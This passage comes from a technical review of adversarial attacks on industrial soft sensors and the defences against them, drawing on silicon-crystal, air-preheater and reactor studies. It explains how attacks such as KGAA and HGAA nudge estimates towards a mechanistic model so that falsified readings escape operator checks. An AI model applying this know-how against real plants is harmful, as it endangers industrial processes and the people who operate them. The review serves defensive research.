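where $y_m$ is the mechanistic model's value and $r$ is a small positive number. The first term is largest when the estimate equals $y_m$, and the second stops the estimate from landing on $y_m$ exactly. The attack therefore pulls the estimate *towards* the mechanistic value. This looks backwards for an attack, but the aim is a plausible false value. Operators may compare the estimate with the mechanistic model, and a false estimate close to that model passes the check.

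Suppose the true value is 0.150, the soft sensor estimates 0.151 and the mechanistic model gives 0.147. A successful attack moves the estimate to about 0.147, which triples the error from 0.001 to 0.003. Moving it to 0.160 would do more damage, but the operator would see that the estimate disagreed with the mechanistic model. The harm therefore depends on how wrong the mechanistic model is, and if that model were exactly right, the attack would correct the soft sensor's error.

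Generating examples this way does not solve the inner problem of adversarial training, because the goal is the most believable error instead of the largest. Training on these examples teaches a model to resist one kind of perturbation, but does not force it to resist a stronger one in another direction.

(The published setting of $r=0.05$ is hard to reconcile with the results. The two terms balance when the estimate is $(r/2)^{1/3}=0.29$ from the mechanistic value, yet in the silicon tests described below the attacked estimates ended up 0.0002 to 0.0009 away. Anyone reproducing the attack should probably treat $r$ as unknown.)

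Guo, Liu and Liu then trained the soft sensor on KGAA examples in the ordinary way, and it lost accuracy on normal readings. Soft sensor researchers call this robust overfitting, meaning that the model fits the adversarial examples in its training set at the expense of other data. In work on image classifiers, the term usually refers more narrowly to a loss of accuracy on *new adversarial examples* as training goes on. The group's later methods are mainly attempts to avoid the loss of accuracy on normal readings.

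### A soft sensor for silicon crystals

The 2024 follow-up tests its defence on the growth of silicon single crystals for semiconductors. A machine slowly pulls the crystal out of molten silicon, and the quality of the crystal depends on the ratio $V/G$, where $V$ is the pulling speed and $G$ is the temperature gradient at the surface where the crystal grows. Keeping this ratio in its normal range limits defects. Hardware sensors struggle to measure it for long periods because of the heat and the strong magnetic fields, so a soft sensor estimates it from eight readings:

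- crystal diameter,
- main heater power,
- the rising speeds of the crystal and the crucible,
- the temperatures of the heating element and the liquid surface,
- the rotation speeds of the crystal and the crucible.

The rising speed of the crystal is $V$. An accurate model has to respond to that reading because a real 5% rise in $V$ at constant $G$ raises $V/G$ by 5%. If someone falsifies the reading, the estimate should not change, but this is possible only if the model can infer from the other seven readings that the speed has not changed.

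The soft sensor is a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 64, 48, 32, 16 and 10 units and about 6,000 adjustable parameters. The substitute has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units and about 3,200 parameters. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 samples to train both networks, 2,000 for validation and 400 for testing, and computed adversarial examples for 200 of the test samples. Few plants have 10,000 values of the primary variable; the Tüpras refinery, for example, had 263.

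### Adversarial examples from accumulated gradients

The defender first builds the substitute, as an attacker would, and computes adversarial examples on it. KGAA follows the newest gradient at every step. The attack works well on the substitute but less well on the real soft sensor, where the false estimates fluctuate and become easier to notice. The two networks have learned the same broad trends from the data, but each has its own small irregularities. A search that follows every gradient closely exploits some that only the substitute has.

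The historical gradient-based adversarial attack (HGAA) keeps KGAA's objective and smooths the search in two ways. It first mixes the new gradient with the previous one,

$$g_{n+1} \leftarrow \alpha\, g_{n+1} + (1-\alpha)\, g_n ,$$

and then adds the result to a running total that decays at each step,

$$m_{n+1} = \mu\, m_n + \frac{g_{n+1}}{\|g_{n+1}\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1}) .$$

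With $\mu=0.55$, after several steps in the same direction, one opposing gradient does not reverse the search, but two in a row do. The search takes 20 steps of $\eta=0.0025$ on inputs scaled to 0–1, so each of the eight readings can move by at most 5% of its range, and all eight can move at once.

The weight $\alpha$ is meant to be large when successive gradients agree. It is half the cosine of the angle between them plus half the distance between them. Guo and colleagues call this distance a similarity, but it grows as the gradients move apart. For gradients of length 1, the formula gives $\alpha=0.5$ if they are identical, 0.5 if they are exactly opposite and 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart. The weight is therefore not reliably larger when gradients agree, and the running total probably produces much of the smoothing.

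The cosine similarity between successive gradients was close to 1 at most steps for HGAA, compared with −0.5 to −0.1 for KGAA. Guo and colleagues conclude that HGAA estimates the attack direction more accurately. Some of this similarity is automatic, because each new HGAA gradient includes part of the previous one. KGAA's negative values would also be expected if its search had reached the target and was overshooting and turning back.

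They call HGAA the stronger attack, meaning harder to notice, because its false estimates are closer to the mechanistic model, differing by 0.0002 on average compared with 0.0009 for KGAA. KGAA caused larger errors against the true value, raising the MAE from 0.0012 to 0.0041, while HGAA raised it to 0.0031.

### Hiding which readings were altered

The second stage is domain-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT). Domain adaptation means making a model work on two sets of data that differ systematically, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. In DAAT, the two sets are the original samples and their altered copies.

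The method cuts the trained soft sensor in two after its third hidden layer. The first part, the feature extractor $E$, turns the eight readings into 32 internal numbers, or features. The second part, the predictor $P$, turns the features into an estimate of $V/G$. A new network, the domain classifier $C$, receives the same features and tries to tell whether they came from original or altered readings. Two losses guide the training:

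$$L_P = \sum_i \bigl(P(E(x_i)) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \sum_i \bigl(P(E(x_i')) - y_i\bigr)^2 ,$$

$$L_C = -\sum_i \ln\bigl(1 - C(E(x_i))\bigr) - \sum_i \ln C(E(x_i')) ,$$

where $x_i'$ is the altered copy of $x_i$ and $C$ outputs the probability that its input was altered. The classifier adjusts its parameters to minimise $L_C$. The feature extractor minimises $L_P-\lambda L_C$, with $\lambda=1$, so it tries to keep the estimates accurate while making the classifier fail.

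A gradient reversal layer sits between $E$ and $C$. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so ordinary training software can serve both aims in one pass. The predictor stays frozen, and training changes only the feature extractor, which holds 88% of the soft sensor's parameters. Training runs for at most 1,000 iterations, after which the classifier is discarded.

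Without the classifier, a network could learn to detect altered readings and correct only those. It would then appear robust on the training examples, but the correction would fail on any alteration the network did not detect. If the features contain no trace of whether a reading was altered, the predictor has to treat altered and unaltered readings alike.

One remaining weakness is that the classifier compares whole collections of features, not individual pairs. It would also fail to separate the two collections if altered high-ratio samples had the features of ordinary low-ratio ones, and only the sensing loss $L_P$ prevents that. Another weakness is that a classifier can fail because it is poor, not because the features match. In the experiment, its loss settled near 1.38, or $2\ln 2$, which is the loss of a classifier that always outputs 50%. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation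 that the extractor has learned common features. Training a new classifier on the trained extractor's features would have been a better check.

### Results on the silicon data

The table gives the MAE in thousandths. DAAT appears twice, once trained with examples from HGAA and once with examples from KGAA. Ordinary adversarial training used the HGAA examples. IDAO, "iterative directly attack output", comes from Kong and Ge's early work on attacks against soft sensors.

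| Test readings | Original model | DAAT with HGAA | DAAT with KGAA | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| HGAA | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| KGAA | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| IDAO | 11.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| RNAA | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Under HGAA and KGAA attacks, the best version of DAAT has an error only 0.1 thousandths higher than on clean readings, and its clean error is lower than the original model's. Training on KGAA examples instead raises the clean error slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4, so whether clean error improves depends on the choice of training attack.

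Ordinary adversarial training almost triples the error on unaltered readings. The retrained model is also twice as accurate on readings altered by HGAA as on unaltered ones. HGAA therefore does not find the worst case for this model, because the perturbation budget also allows leaving the readings unaltered, which produces a larger error.

A likely cause is that the defender computes one altered copy of each training sample on the substitute and uses it throughout training, instead of searching again after each update. If the HGAA copies mostly shift the estimate in the same direction, the network can lower its training loss by shifting its estimates back, but it then makes the same correction on unaltered readings. The error sizes fit this explanation. HGAA leaves the estimates 0.2 thousandths from the mechanistic model and 3.1 thousandths from the truth, so the mechanistic model's own mean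 error must lie between 2.9 and 3.3 thousandths. An unnecessary correction of about that size would account for most of the clean error of 3.4 thousandths.

DAAT's loss includes the unaltered samples, which by itself discourages such a correction. The published comparison does not separate this effect from that of the domain classifier. A run with $\lambda=0$ would have separated them by removing the classifier's influence while keeping both kinds of sample. Without that test, the drop from 3.4 to 1.0 is good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for domain adaptation. DAAT also trains the finished soft sensor for longer, which may explain part of the improvement from 1.2 to 1.0. The table has no row for a model given the extra training on clean data alone, and no spread over repeated runs.

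The RNAA results are much less favourable. DAAT reduces the error only from 3.2 to 3.1, and ordinary adversarial training raises it to 4.0. The attack adds 2.0 thousandths to the original model's clean error and 2.1 to the DAAT model's, so DAAT gives no protection against it. Guo and colleagues list RNAA with HGAA and KGAA as one of three practical attacks, but they don't spell out the abbreviation or cite a source, so readers cannot tell what kind of alteration defeats the defence.

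IDAO is still the most damaging attack after every kind of training except DAAT with KGAA examples, where RNAA does slightly more damage. Guo and colleagues give IDAO less weight because it shifts the estimate so far that an operator would notice. This is reasonable where a person has time to question the estimate, but less reassuring in a control loop, where a valve may move before anyone looks. When describing earlier tests on ammonia synthesis, Guo and colleagues warn that false estimates from IDAO could lead engineers to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature without cause.

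These results suggest that the network learned to undo one family of alterations. HGAA and KGAA share an objective, and training on either protects well against both, but only partly against IDAO and not at all against RNAA. A network that had learned to ignore input changes of 0.05 would do about equally well against any attack of that size. However, the paper does not give the size of the IDAO and RNAA alterations, and larger ones would explain part of the difference.

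### Training only on small alterations

The group's next defence combines an adversarially trained network with a detector instead of relying on one network to withstand every alteration. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, published online by *Acta Automatica Sinica* in June 2026, Guo, Li and colleagues start from two complementary problems: detectors miss small alterations, and adversarial training causes robust overfitting. They therefore train the network only on small alterations and leave large ones to the detector. Readings that raise no alarm go to the retrained network, which produces the final estimate.

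The theoretical claim is that adversarial training on small alterations alone does more to relieve robust overfitting. A simple inequality shows why one would expect this. Let $K$ be the largest ratio of output change to input change that the network can show. Then for any alteration $e$,

$$|f(x)-y| \;\le\; |f(x+e)-y| + K\|e\| .$$

The left side is the clean error, and the first term on the right is the error on the altered sample, which training makes small. The two differ by at most $K\|e\|$. If $K=1$ and the error on altered samples is 0.02, the clean error can be as high as 0.07 with alterations of size 0.05, but no higher than 0.03 with alterations of size 0.01. Small alterations keep the training data close to the data the soft sensor will normally receive, so a network that fits the altered samples cannot do very badly on the originals. The paper also cites *On the Impact of Hard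 Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2024), which connects overfitting in classifiers to the hardest training examples.

The same inequality shows the limitation of training a network with perturbations of size 0.01. The training includes none as large as 0.05, so protection against those has to come from another method.

As the name suggests, the "feature-anchored" training ties the features of altered readings to fixed reference points. If the reference for each altered sample is the feature vector of the original version of that sample, this would fix the weakness of the domain classifier, which compares only collections of features.

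The test case is another soft sensor, which estimates the thermal deformation of the rotor in a power station's air preheater. The rotor is a large, slowly turning drum that carries heat from the exhaust gas to the incoming air, and it bends as it warms unevenly. The tests use IDAO, KGAA, HGAA and the group's KAGAN, a knowledge-aided generative adversarial network. In KAGAN, a second neural network produces the alterations without following a substitute's gradient. The MAE values were as follows:

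| Attack | Altered: original model | Altered: standard training | Altered: feature-anchored | Clean: original model | Clean: standard training | Clean: feature-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 0.0421 | 0.0391 | 0.0282 | 0.0391 | 0.0410 | 0.0386 |
| KGAA | 0.0415 | 0.0310 | 0.0197 | 0.0341 | 0.0361 | 0.0349 |
| HGAA | 0.0446 | 0.0267 | 0.0136 | 0.0329 | 0.0358 | 0.0338 |
| KAGAN | 0.0375 | 0.0287 | 0.0263 | 0.0326 | 0.0349 | 0.0328 |

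Feature-anchored training lowers the original model's error on slightly altered readings by 30% to 70%, compared with 7% to 40% for standard adversarial training. On clean readings, standard adversarial training makes the model 5% to 9% worse than the original. Feature anchoring removes most of that loss, leaving the model between 1% better and 3% worse. Robust overfitting was evidently a much smaller problem here than on the silicon data, where standard adversarial training nearly tripled the clean error.

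The attacks were also modest. The small alterations raised the original model's error by about 8% for IDAO and 36% for HGAA. These percentages are approximate because the original model's clean error differs from row to row, so the rows do not all use the same test samples.

As on the silicon data, the retrained models are often more accurate on altered readings than on clean ones. The anchored model's error under HGAA is 0.0136, less than half its clean error. The altered readings must contain information that the clean ones lack, or present the same information in a form that is easier to use, because reduced sensitivity alone would make the network's estimates nearly the same on both.

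The attacks' objective may explain this. KGAA and HGAA pull the estimate towards the mechanistic value, so the direction of the alteration depends on whether that value lies above or below the substitute's estimate. A network trained on altered readings together with true values can learn to use this direction as a clue to the true value. Researchers working on image classifiers call a similar effect label leaking, where the attack uses the correct label and the alteration reveals it. An attacker who chose the direction differently would not provide this clue and might mislead the network. IDAO does not aim at the mechanistic value, and the anchored model's error under IDAO is twice its error under HGAA. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

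A second comparison separates the effects of training alteration size and training method. Its values for the anchored model match those in the KGAA row above, so both sets of results can go in one table.

| Training | Small alterations | Clean readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0415 | 0.0341 |
| Standard | 0.0310 | 0.0361 |
| Standard, small alterations only | 0.0238 | 0.0361 |
| Domain-adaptive, small alterations only | 0.0217 | 0.0351 |
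| Feature-anchored, small alterations only | 0.0197 | 0.0349 |

Assuming that the second row used larger alterations, restricting their size accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement from 0.0310 to 0.0197 on altered readings. It makes no difference on clean readings, where both standard versions have an error of 0.0361. This fits poorly with the theory, because a reduction in robust overfitting should have lowered the clean error. The improvement on clean readings comes from the methods that act on features, and domain-adaptive training already achieves most of it. Anchoring lowers the error by a further 0.0020 on altered readings and 0.0002 on clean ones, but the second difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

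The detector looks for large alterations using a method called bidirectional consistency discrimination. It caught 97.95% (KAGAN) to 99.45% (IDAO) of them, and 97.10% to 98.95% of its alarms were correct.

The network receives any large alterations that the detector misses, but it was trained only on small ones. The detector missed about one in 50 KAGAN examples, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one to get through. The choice of threshold matters because it determines which alterations reach the network. When the detector raises an alarm, the plant has no trustworthy estimate for that moment, so a control loop that relies on the soft sensor needs a fallback.

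### How much evidence is there?

The results for the two newer defences come from one research group and two processes, a crystal furnace and an air preheater. Runyuan Guo and Han Liu co-wrote all three papers on defences. The group also designed KGAA, HGAA, KAGAN and the detector, so IDAO is the only attack in the 2026 tests from outside the group. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to validate DAAT on other cases. The rotor experiment does some of this by including a domain-adaptive model, which beat standard training by a much smaller margin than on the silicon data.

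Other groups have worked on related problems. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training-Based Deep Layer-Wise Probabilistic Network*, used adversarial training to improve soft sensor modelling. *A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* addresses broken sensors rather than attacks. In *Adversarial attacks on industrial soft sensors*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduced an attack that uses diffusion models, the kind of generative network behind many image generators. The 2026 defence paper cites this attack but does not include it in its results tables.

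Reviews also suggest that the literature is thin. *Robustness Analysis of a Fast Virtual Temperature Sensor* compares recent papers on virtual sensors, another name for soft sensors, and finds that only a few deal with robustness or generalisation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* ("Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems"), write that nobody had previously reviewed the subject comprehensively. Adversarial training is far more common for classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review of attacks and defences for connected industrial equipment, lists it among the most widely used defences. The gains it reports vary widely. In one test, which used only a single-step attack, retraining recovered only about 6% of performance for a random forest and 11% for a single decision tree.

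The soft sensor results are also hard to check independently. The silicon data are available only on request from the corresponding author, and a new group would also need the mechanistic model that both KGAA and HGAA depend on. Research on fault classifiers is easier to repeat. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) tests six attacks and five defences on three kinds of neural network, using the public Tennessee Eastman data, and publishes its code. A comparable benchmark for soft sensors would let researchers test domain-adaptive and feature-anchored training against the same attacks, on a process that neither method's designers chose.

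## Limiting how strongly the estimate reacts to its inputs

The networks that Guo and colleagues trained on KGAA and HGAA examples withstood those two attacks much better than attacks of other designs. A limit on the model's sensitivity does not depend on a training attack in this way, because it covers every alteration of a given size, including kinds that nobody has tried yet. The limit takes the form of a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function can show. If a soft sensor $f$ has constant $L$, then for any readings $x$ and any alteration $e$,

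$$|f(x+e)-f(x)| \le L\,\|e\| .$$

The worst-case error is therefore at most the clean error plus $L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. This bound holds however the attacker searches, so gradient masking cannot produce a falsely good result. For a linear model, $L$ is the dual norm of the coefficients, and an attacker can reach the bound. For a differentiable network, $L$ is the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in the input domain, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

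Such a guarantee is more useful for a soft sensor than for a classifier. It limits how far the estimate can shift, in the units of the primary variable, for every set of readings, whereas for a classifier it helps only where the winning class leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. The guarantee also holds for alterations larger than any chosen budget, with the limit growing in proportion to the alteration. It therefore covers a thermometer stuck three standard deviations from the true value, although the resulting limit of $3L$ standard deviations is too loose to be much use.

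The value of $L$ depends on the norm and the scaling. Most of the work below uses the $\ell_2$ norm. If each of $d$ readings can move by $\delta$, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is $\delta\sqrt d$, so a change of 0.05 in each of the debutanizer model's 49 inputs has size 0.35. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the constant on raw readings is the constant on scaled readings multiplied by the norm of the scaling matrix. For example, the debutanizer pressure in the LPG data of Sifakis and colleagues has a standard deviation of about 0.028 bar. The same soft sensor that has $L=1$ on standardised inputs could therefore change by up to 36 standard deviations of its output per bar.

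Modellers can keep $L$ small with a hard limit or with a smoothness penalty. A hard limit restricts the weights and activation functions so that training cannot produce a network steeper than the limit. A smoothness penalty adds a term to the training loss that discourages steep responses, but only at the points where training evaluates the term.

### Multiplying the layer norms

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function. The constant vector cancels when we compare two inputs. The matrix can stretch the difference between them by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, $\|W\|_2$. Common activation functions such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the hyperbolic tangent have slopes of at most 1, so they cannot stretch it further. A change in the readings passes through the layers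 in turn, and for $K$ layers this gives

$$L \;\le\; \|W_K\|_2\,\|W_{K-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2 .$$

The bound is easy to compute but often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two signals and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, although the two matrices together leave every input unchanged. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

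Activation functions also make the bound looser. A network can compute $f(x)=x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both weight matrices then have norm $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. The two units are never active together, but the product of norms doesn't account for this. Such factors multiply with depth. The silicon soft sensor of Guo and colleagues has six weight matrices, and if each had norm 2, the bound would be 64 whatever the true constant was.

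Luo and colleagues correct a smaller source of slack. Earlier literature gave the sigmoid function a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the correct value is 1/4, which lowers the bound for a network with three sigmoid layers by a factor of 64. They also compare methods that give tighter estimates:

- LipSDP solves a convex optimisation problem and returns a smaller bound that is still valid.
- LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded domain, for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, at a much higher computational cost.
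- CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients. It handles large networks and often comes close, but it can miss a steep spot and guarantees nothing.

Many soft sensors are small (the silicon one has about 6,000 parameters), so even the methods that need the most computation may be practical for them. But self-attention, the main component of transformers, usually has no global Lipschitz constant, because it becomes steeper as its inputs grow. A soft sensor that uses it can have a guaranteed sensitivity limit only within a stated range of readings.

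### Keeping the network flexible under a hard limit

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm, which gives a matrix of norm 1. Training software estimates the norm by power iteration, which starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. If every layer has norm 1, then $L\le1$ for the whole network, and multiplying the output by a number $K$ raises the limit to $K$.

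The product bound is now safe to use, but it is loose, so the network may be much flatter than the limit allows. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) trace much of this to the activation function. A ReLU unit that stays positive preserves the slope but acts linearly. To bend the function, it has to switch off for some inputs, and the slope is lost there. They prove that a network must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and its activation functions act on each signal separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. Such a network cannot represent even the absolute value $|x|$.

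The replacement is GroupSort, which divides the signals in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two and the larger value first, it turns (0, 3, 4, 2) into (3, 0, 4, 2). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so no slope disappears. It is still nonlinear, because the order depends on the input.

The absolute value function shows the difference between GroupSort and ReLU. The first layer computes $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, GroupSort returns $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and a final layer with weights $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ combines them into $|x|$. Both weight matrices have norm 1. With ReLU in place of GroupSort and final weights of $1/\sqrt2$ each, the result is $|x|/2$, which is half as steep as $|x|$.

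Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value, and signals in the other directions may still shrink from layer to layer. Anil and colleagues therefore push *all* the singular values to 1 with an iteration named after Björck, which in its simplest form is

$$W \leftarrow W\bigl(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\bigr).$$

Each iteration changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s-0.5s^3$. A value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. Training uses two or three iterations at each forward pass and 15 or more at the end, to make the limit tight. The finished soft sensor stores the resulting matrices, so the iterations add no computation when it runs.

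These networks can still fit a wide range of functions. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with constant 1 as closely as desired, using a matrix norm suited to $\ell_\infty$ changes. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, proved this for the spectral norm. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) has a similar result for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. That result holds even when each layer has only three more units than the network has inputs. These theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a few hundred laboratory results will find it. They also don't apply if the true function is steeper than the limit.

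### A simulated reactor with noisy training data

Tan and Wu applied the method to a simulated stirred tank in which substance A reacts to form B and releases heat. The network takes the concentration of A, the temperature, the feed concentration and the heating rate, and predicts the concentration and temperature 0.001 hours (3.6 seconds) later for a controller that plans ahead. Its inputs include the current values of both quantities it predicts, so it is not a soft sensor in the usual sense. It is still a regression model on process readings, and a hard limit should have a similar effect on a soft sensor.

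Tan and Wu's sensitivity-limited network consists of SpectralDense layers, which combine a weight matrix of spectral norm 1 with GroupSort on pairs, followed by an ordinary linear layer. The norm of the final layer's matrix bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Tan and Wu simulated 20,000 samples and used 10,500 for training. With clean data and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, the network reached a mean squared error of 0.000028 in scaled units.

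The main comparison used much larger networks, with and without the sensitivity limit, trained on data with added Gaussian noise. The table gives their mean squared errors on test data.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Noise (standard deviation) | Error, ordinary | Error, limited | $L$, ordinary | $L$, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.1 | 0.0046 | 0.000036 | 245 | 1.12 |
| 1,280 | 0.1 | 0.0069 | 0.000039 | 268 | 1.12 |
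| 640 | 0.2 | 0.0169 | 0.000021 | 251 | 1.11 |
| 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.0310 | 0.000014 | 929 | 1.11 |

The ordinary networks learned much of the noise, and their test errors are between 42% and 77% of the noise variance (0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.1). The limited networks could not follow such jagged data, so they averaged out the noise, and their errors were about 130 to 2,200 times smaller. The limited networks' two errors at the higher noise level may be misprints. Tan and Wu give improvement factors of 81 and 222 for those rows, which would fit errors ten times as large. A misprint would also explain why the limited networks appear more accurate with more noise. In the controller simulation, which used 640 neurons and the lower noise level, the ordinary network caused large oscillations in the control actions, while the limited one behaved much like the exact reactor equations.

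If an attacker moves each of the four scaled inputs by 0.05, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is $0.05\sqrt4=0.1$, so the limited network's predictions can shift by at most about 0.11. For the ordinary networks, the bounds are 24.5 to 93, many times the normal spread of the data. Even a bound of 24.5 provides no useful guarantee, but an attack would not necessarily achieve such a shift, because a network may be that steep only in a region much smaller than 0.1.

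Tan and Wu tested noise in the training data but did not test attacks. The bound of 0.11 follows from the weights, so it doesn't need to be confirmed by an attack. It is unknown how much worse the ordinary networks would do under attack. The constants for those networks may be somewhat too high, because Tan and Wu computed them with LipBaB, which they describe as an approximation algorithm.

The size of the networks also favoured the limited design. Two layers of 640 neurons have about 415,000 parameters, and two layers of 1,280 have 1.6 million. With only 10,500 training samples, an ordinary network of either size was almost certain to fit the noise. The 40-neuron network that was adequate for the clean data has about 1,900 parameters. The comparison does not include an ordinary network of that size or a large one with weight decay, either of which would have been a more realistic baseline.

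The limit on the final layer is ambiguous, which matters to anyone copying the design. The paper describes a maximum of 1 on the absolute value of each weight, which for 640 neurons and two outputs would allow a constant of up to 35.8. The TensorFlow function that Tan and Wu used, max_norm, instead limits the combined length of the weights feeding each output, which allows at most 1.41. The measured constants of about 1.1 are consistent with either limit.

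A limit near 1 also suited this task unusually well. A reactor changes very little in 3.6 seconds, so the correct prediction is close to the current state, and a function that returns its input has a constant of exactly 1. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a constant of 1.11 with respect to the current state for a different simulated reactor and a half-minute interval. The accuracy in the table is therefore good evidence that a limit of the right size reduces accuracy only slightly, but a soft sensor may need a larger limit.

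### Recurrent networks and later designs

Plant data are time series, and many soft sensors use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the hard limit to these networks in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*. They also wanted the output to be a convex function of the input, so that a controller could optimise over it quickly. Convexity rules out GroupSort and requires non-negative weights, which rule out the Björck iteration. The network therefore uses spectral normalisation and ReLU, which make it somewhat less flexible.

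Wang and colleagues used a similar simulated reactor and added noise to the training outputs. The limited network's estimated Lipschitz constant stayed below 1 and its test error stayed low, while the estimated constants of a plain recurrent network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) grew with the noise. They estimated each constant by drawing random pairs of inputs and taking the largest ratio of output change to input change. Random pairs can easily miss the steepest place, so these estimates are lower bounds and can't certify that a network's sensitivity stays below a given limit.

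The certificate has to come from the proof that the constant is at most 1, which holds only if the input changes are added up over all time steps. Suppose a single recurrent unit has input and recurrent weights just below 1. If an attacker raises a positive reading by 0.05 for ten steps, the state accumulates almost the full shift at each step, and the estimate moves by nearly 0.5. A transmitter with a constant false offset produces the same pattern. A plant that relies on such a bound should multiply the permitted change by the number of time steps in the window, or require a recurrent weight well below 1. With a recurrent weight of 0.5, the total shift in this case cannot exceed 0.10.

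Another result in the paper shows that the effect of the limit depends on the task. A convex recurrent network without a Lipschitz limit also had estimated Lipschitz constants below 1 with up to 128 neurons per layer. At 32 neurons, the limit raised the test error from 0.000089 to 0.00046. At 256 neurons, the unlimited network's training broke down and its estimated constant rose to 29, while the limited network remained stable with an error of 0.000077.

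Later designs let the modeller set the Lipschitz constant directly. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), every hidden layer has constant 1 and a single number $\gamma$ sets the bound for the whole network. This is more convenient than restricting the final weights indirectly, but the modeller still has to choose $\gamma$.

### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

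Smoothness penalties leave the network's design alone and change the training loss. For a small alteration $e$, the loss $\ell$ changes by approximately the product of its gradient and $e$. The largest value of that product within the budget is $\delta$ times the dual norm of the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\delta}\ell(x+e)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\delta\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_* .$$

Training on the right-hand side approximates adversarial training without searching for adversarial inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this approximation and shows that training on equal shares of altered and unaltered samples corresponds to half the penalty.

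For squared error the penalty becomes $2\delta\,|r|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$, where $r$ is the error on the unaltered sample. For a linear model this is the middle term of the exact expansion given earlier, and the approximation drops the last term, $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. The omission matters most where the model fits well. With coefficients of 0.8 and −0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the exact loss increase for a sample with an error of 0.10 is 0.0172, and the approximation gives 0.0130. For an error of 0.01, the exact increase is 0.0055 and the approximation gives 0.0013. On a sample that the network fits perfectly, the penalty is zero even if the network's gradient there is large.

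A regression model can avoid this problem by penalising the gradient of its output, for example with $\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, because this penalty does not shrink as the fit improves. If the model has several outputs, their derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, and the term is called a Jacobian penalty. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) uses this approach, penalising the sum of the absolute derivatives of each output.

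Penalizing the input gradient is an older idea than adversarial examples. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces it to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in the early 1990s for a quadratic loss under the name double backpropagation. The name refers to the two passes of automatic differentiation, the first to compute the gradient with respect to the inputs and the second to compute how the penalty on that gradient depends on the parameters. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces the second differentiation with a finite difference, which compares the loss at $x$ with the loss a short step away along the gradient. This is considerably faster for large networks, but either version should be fast enough for a soft sensor with a few thousand parameters.

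Few studies test these penalties on process data. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Method Based on Multivariable Time Series Data*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) added a Jacobian penalty to an autoencoder and tested the model against their own attacks on BATADAL, a public dataset from industrial water treatment. Their model detects attacks rather than estimating a process quantity, so the result is only indirect evidence for soft sensors. The Tennessee Eastman comparison of defences for fault classifiers also includes gradient regularisation.

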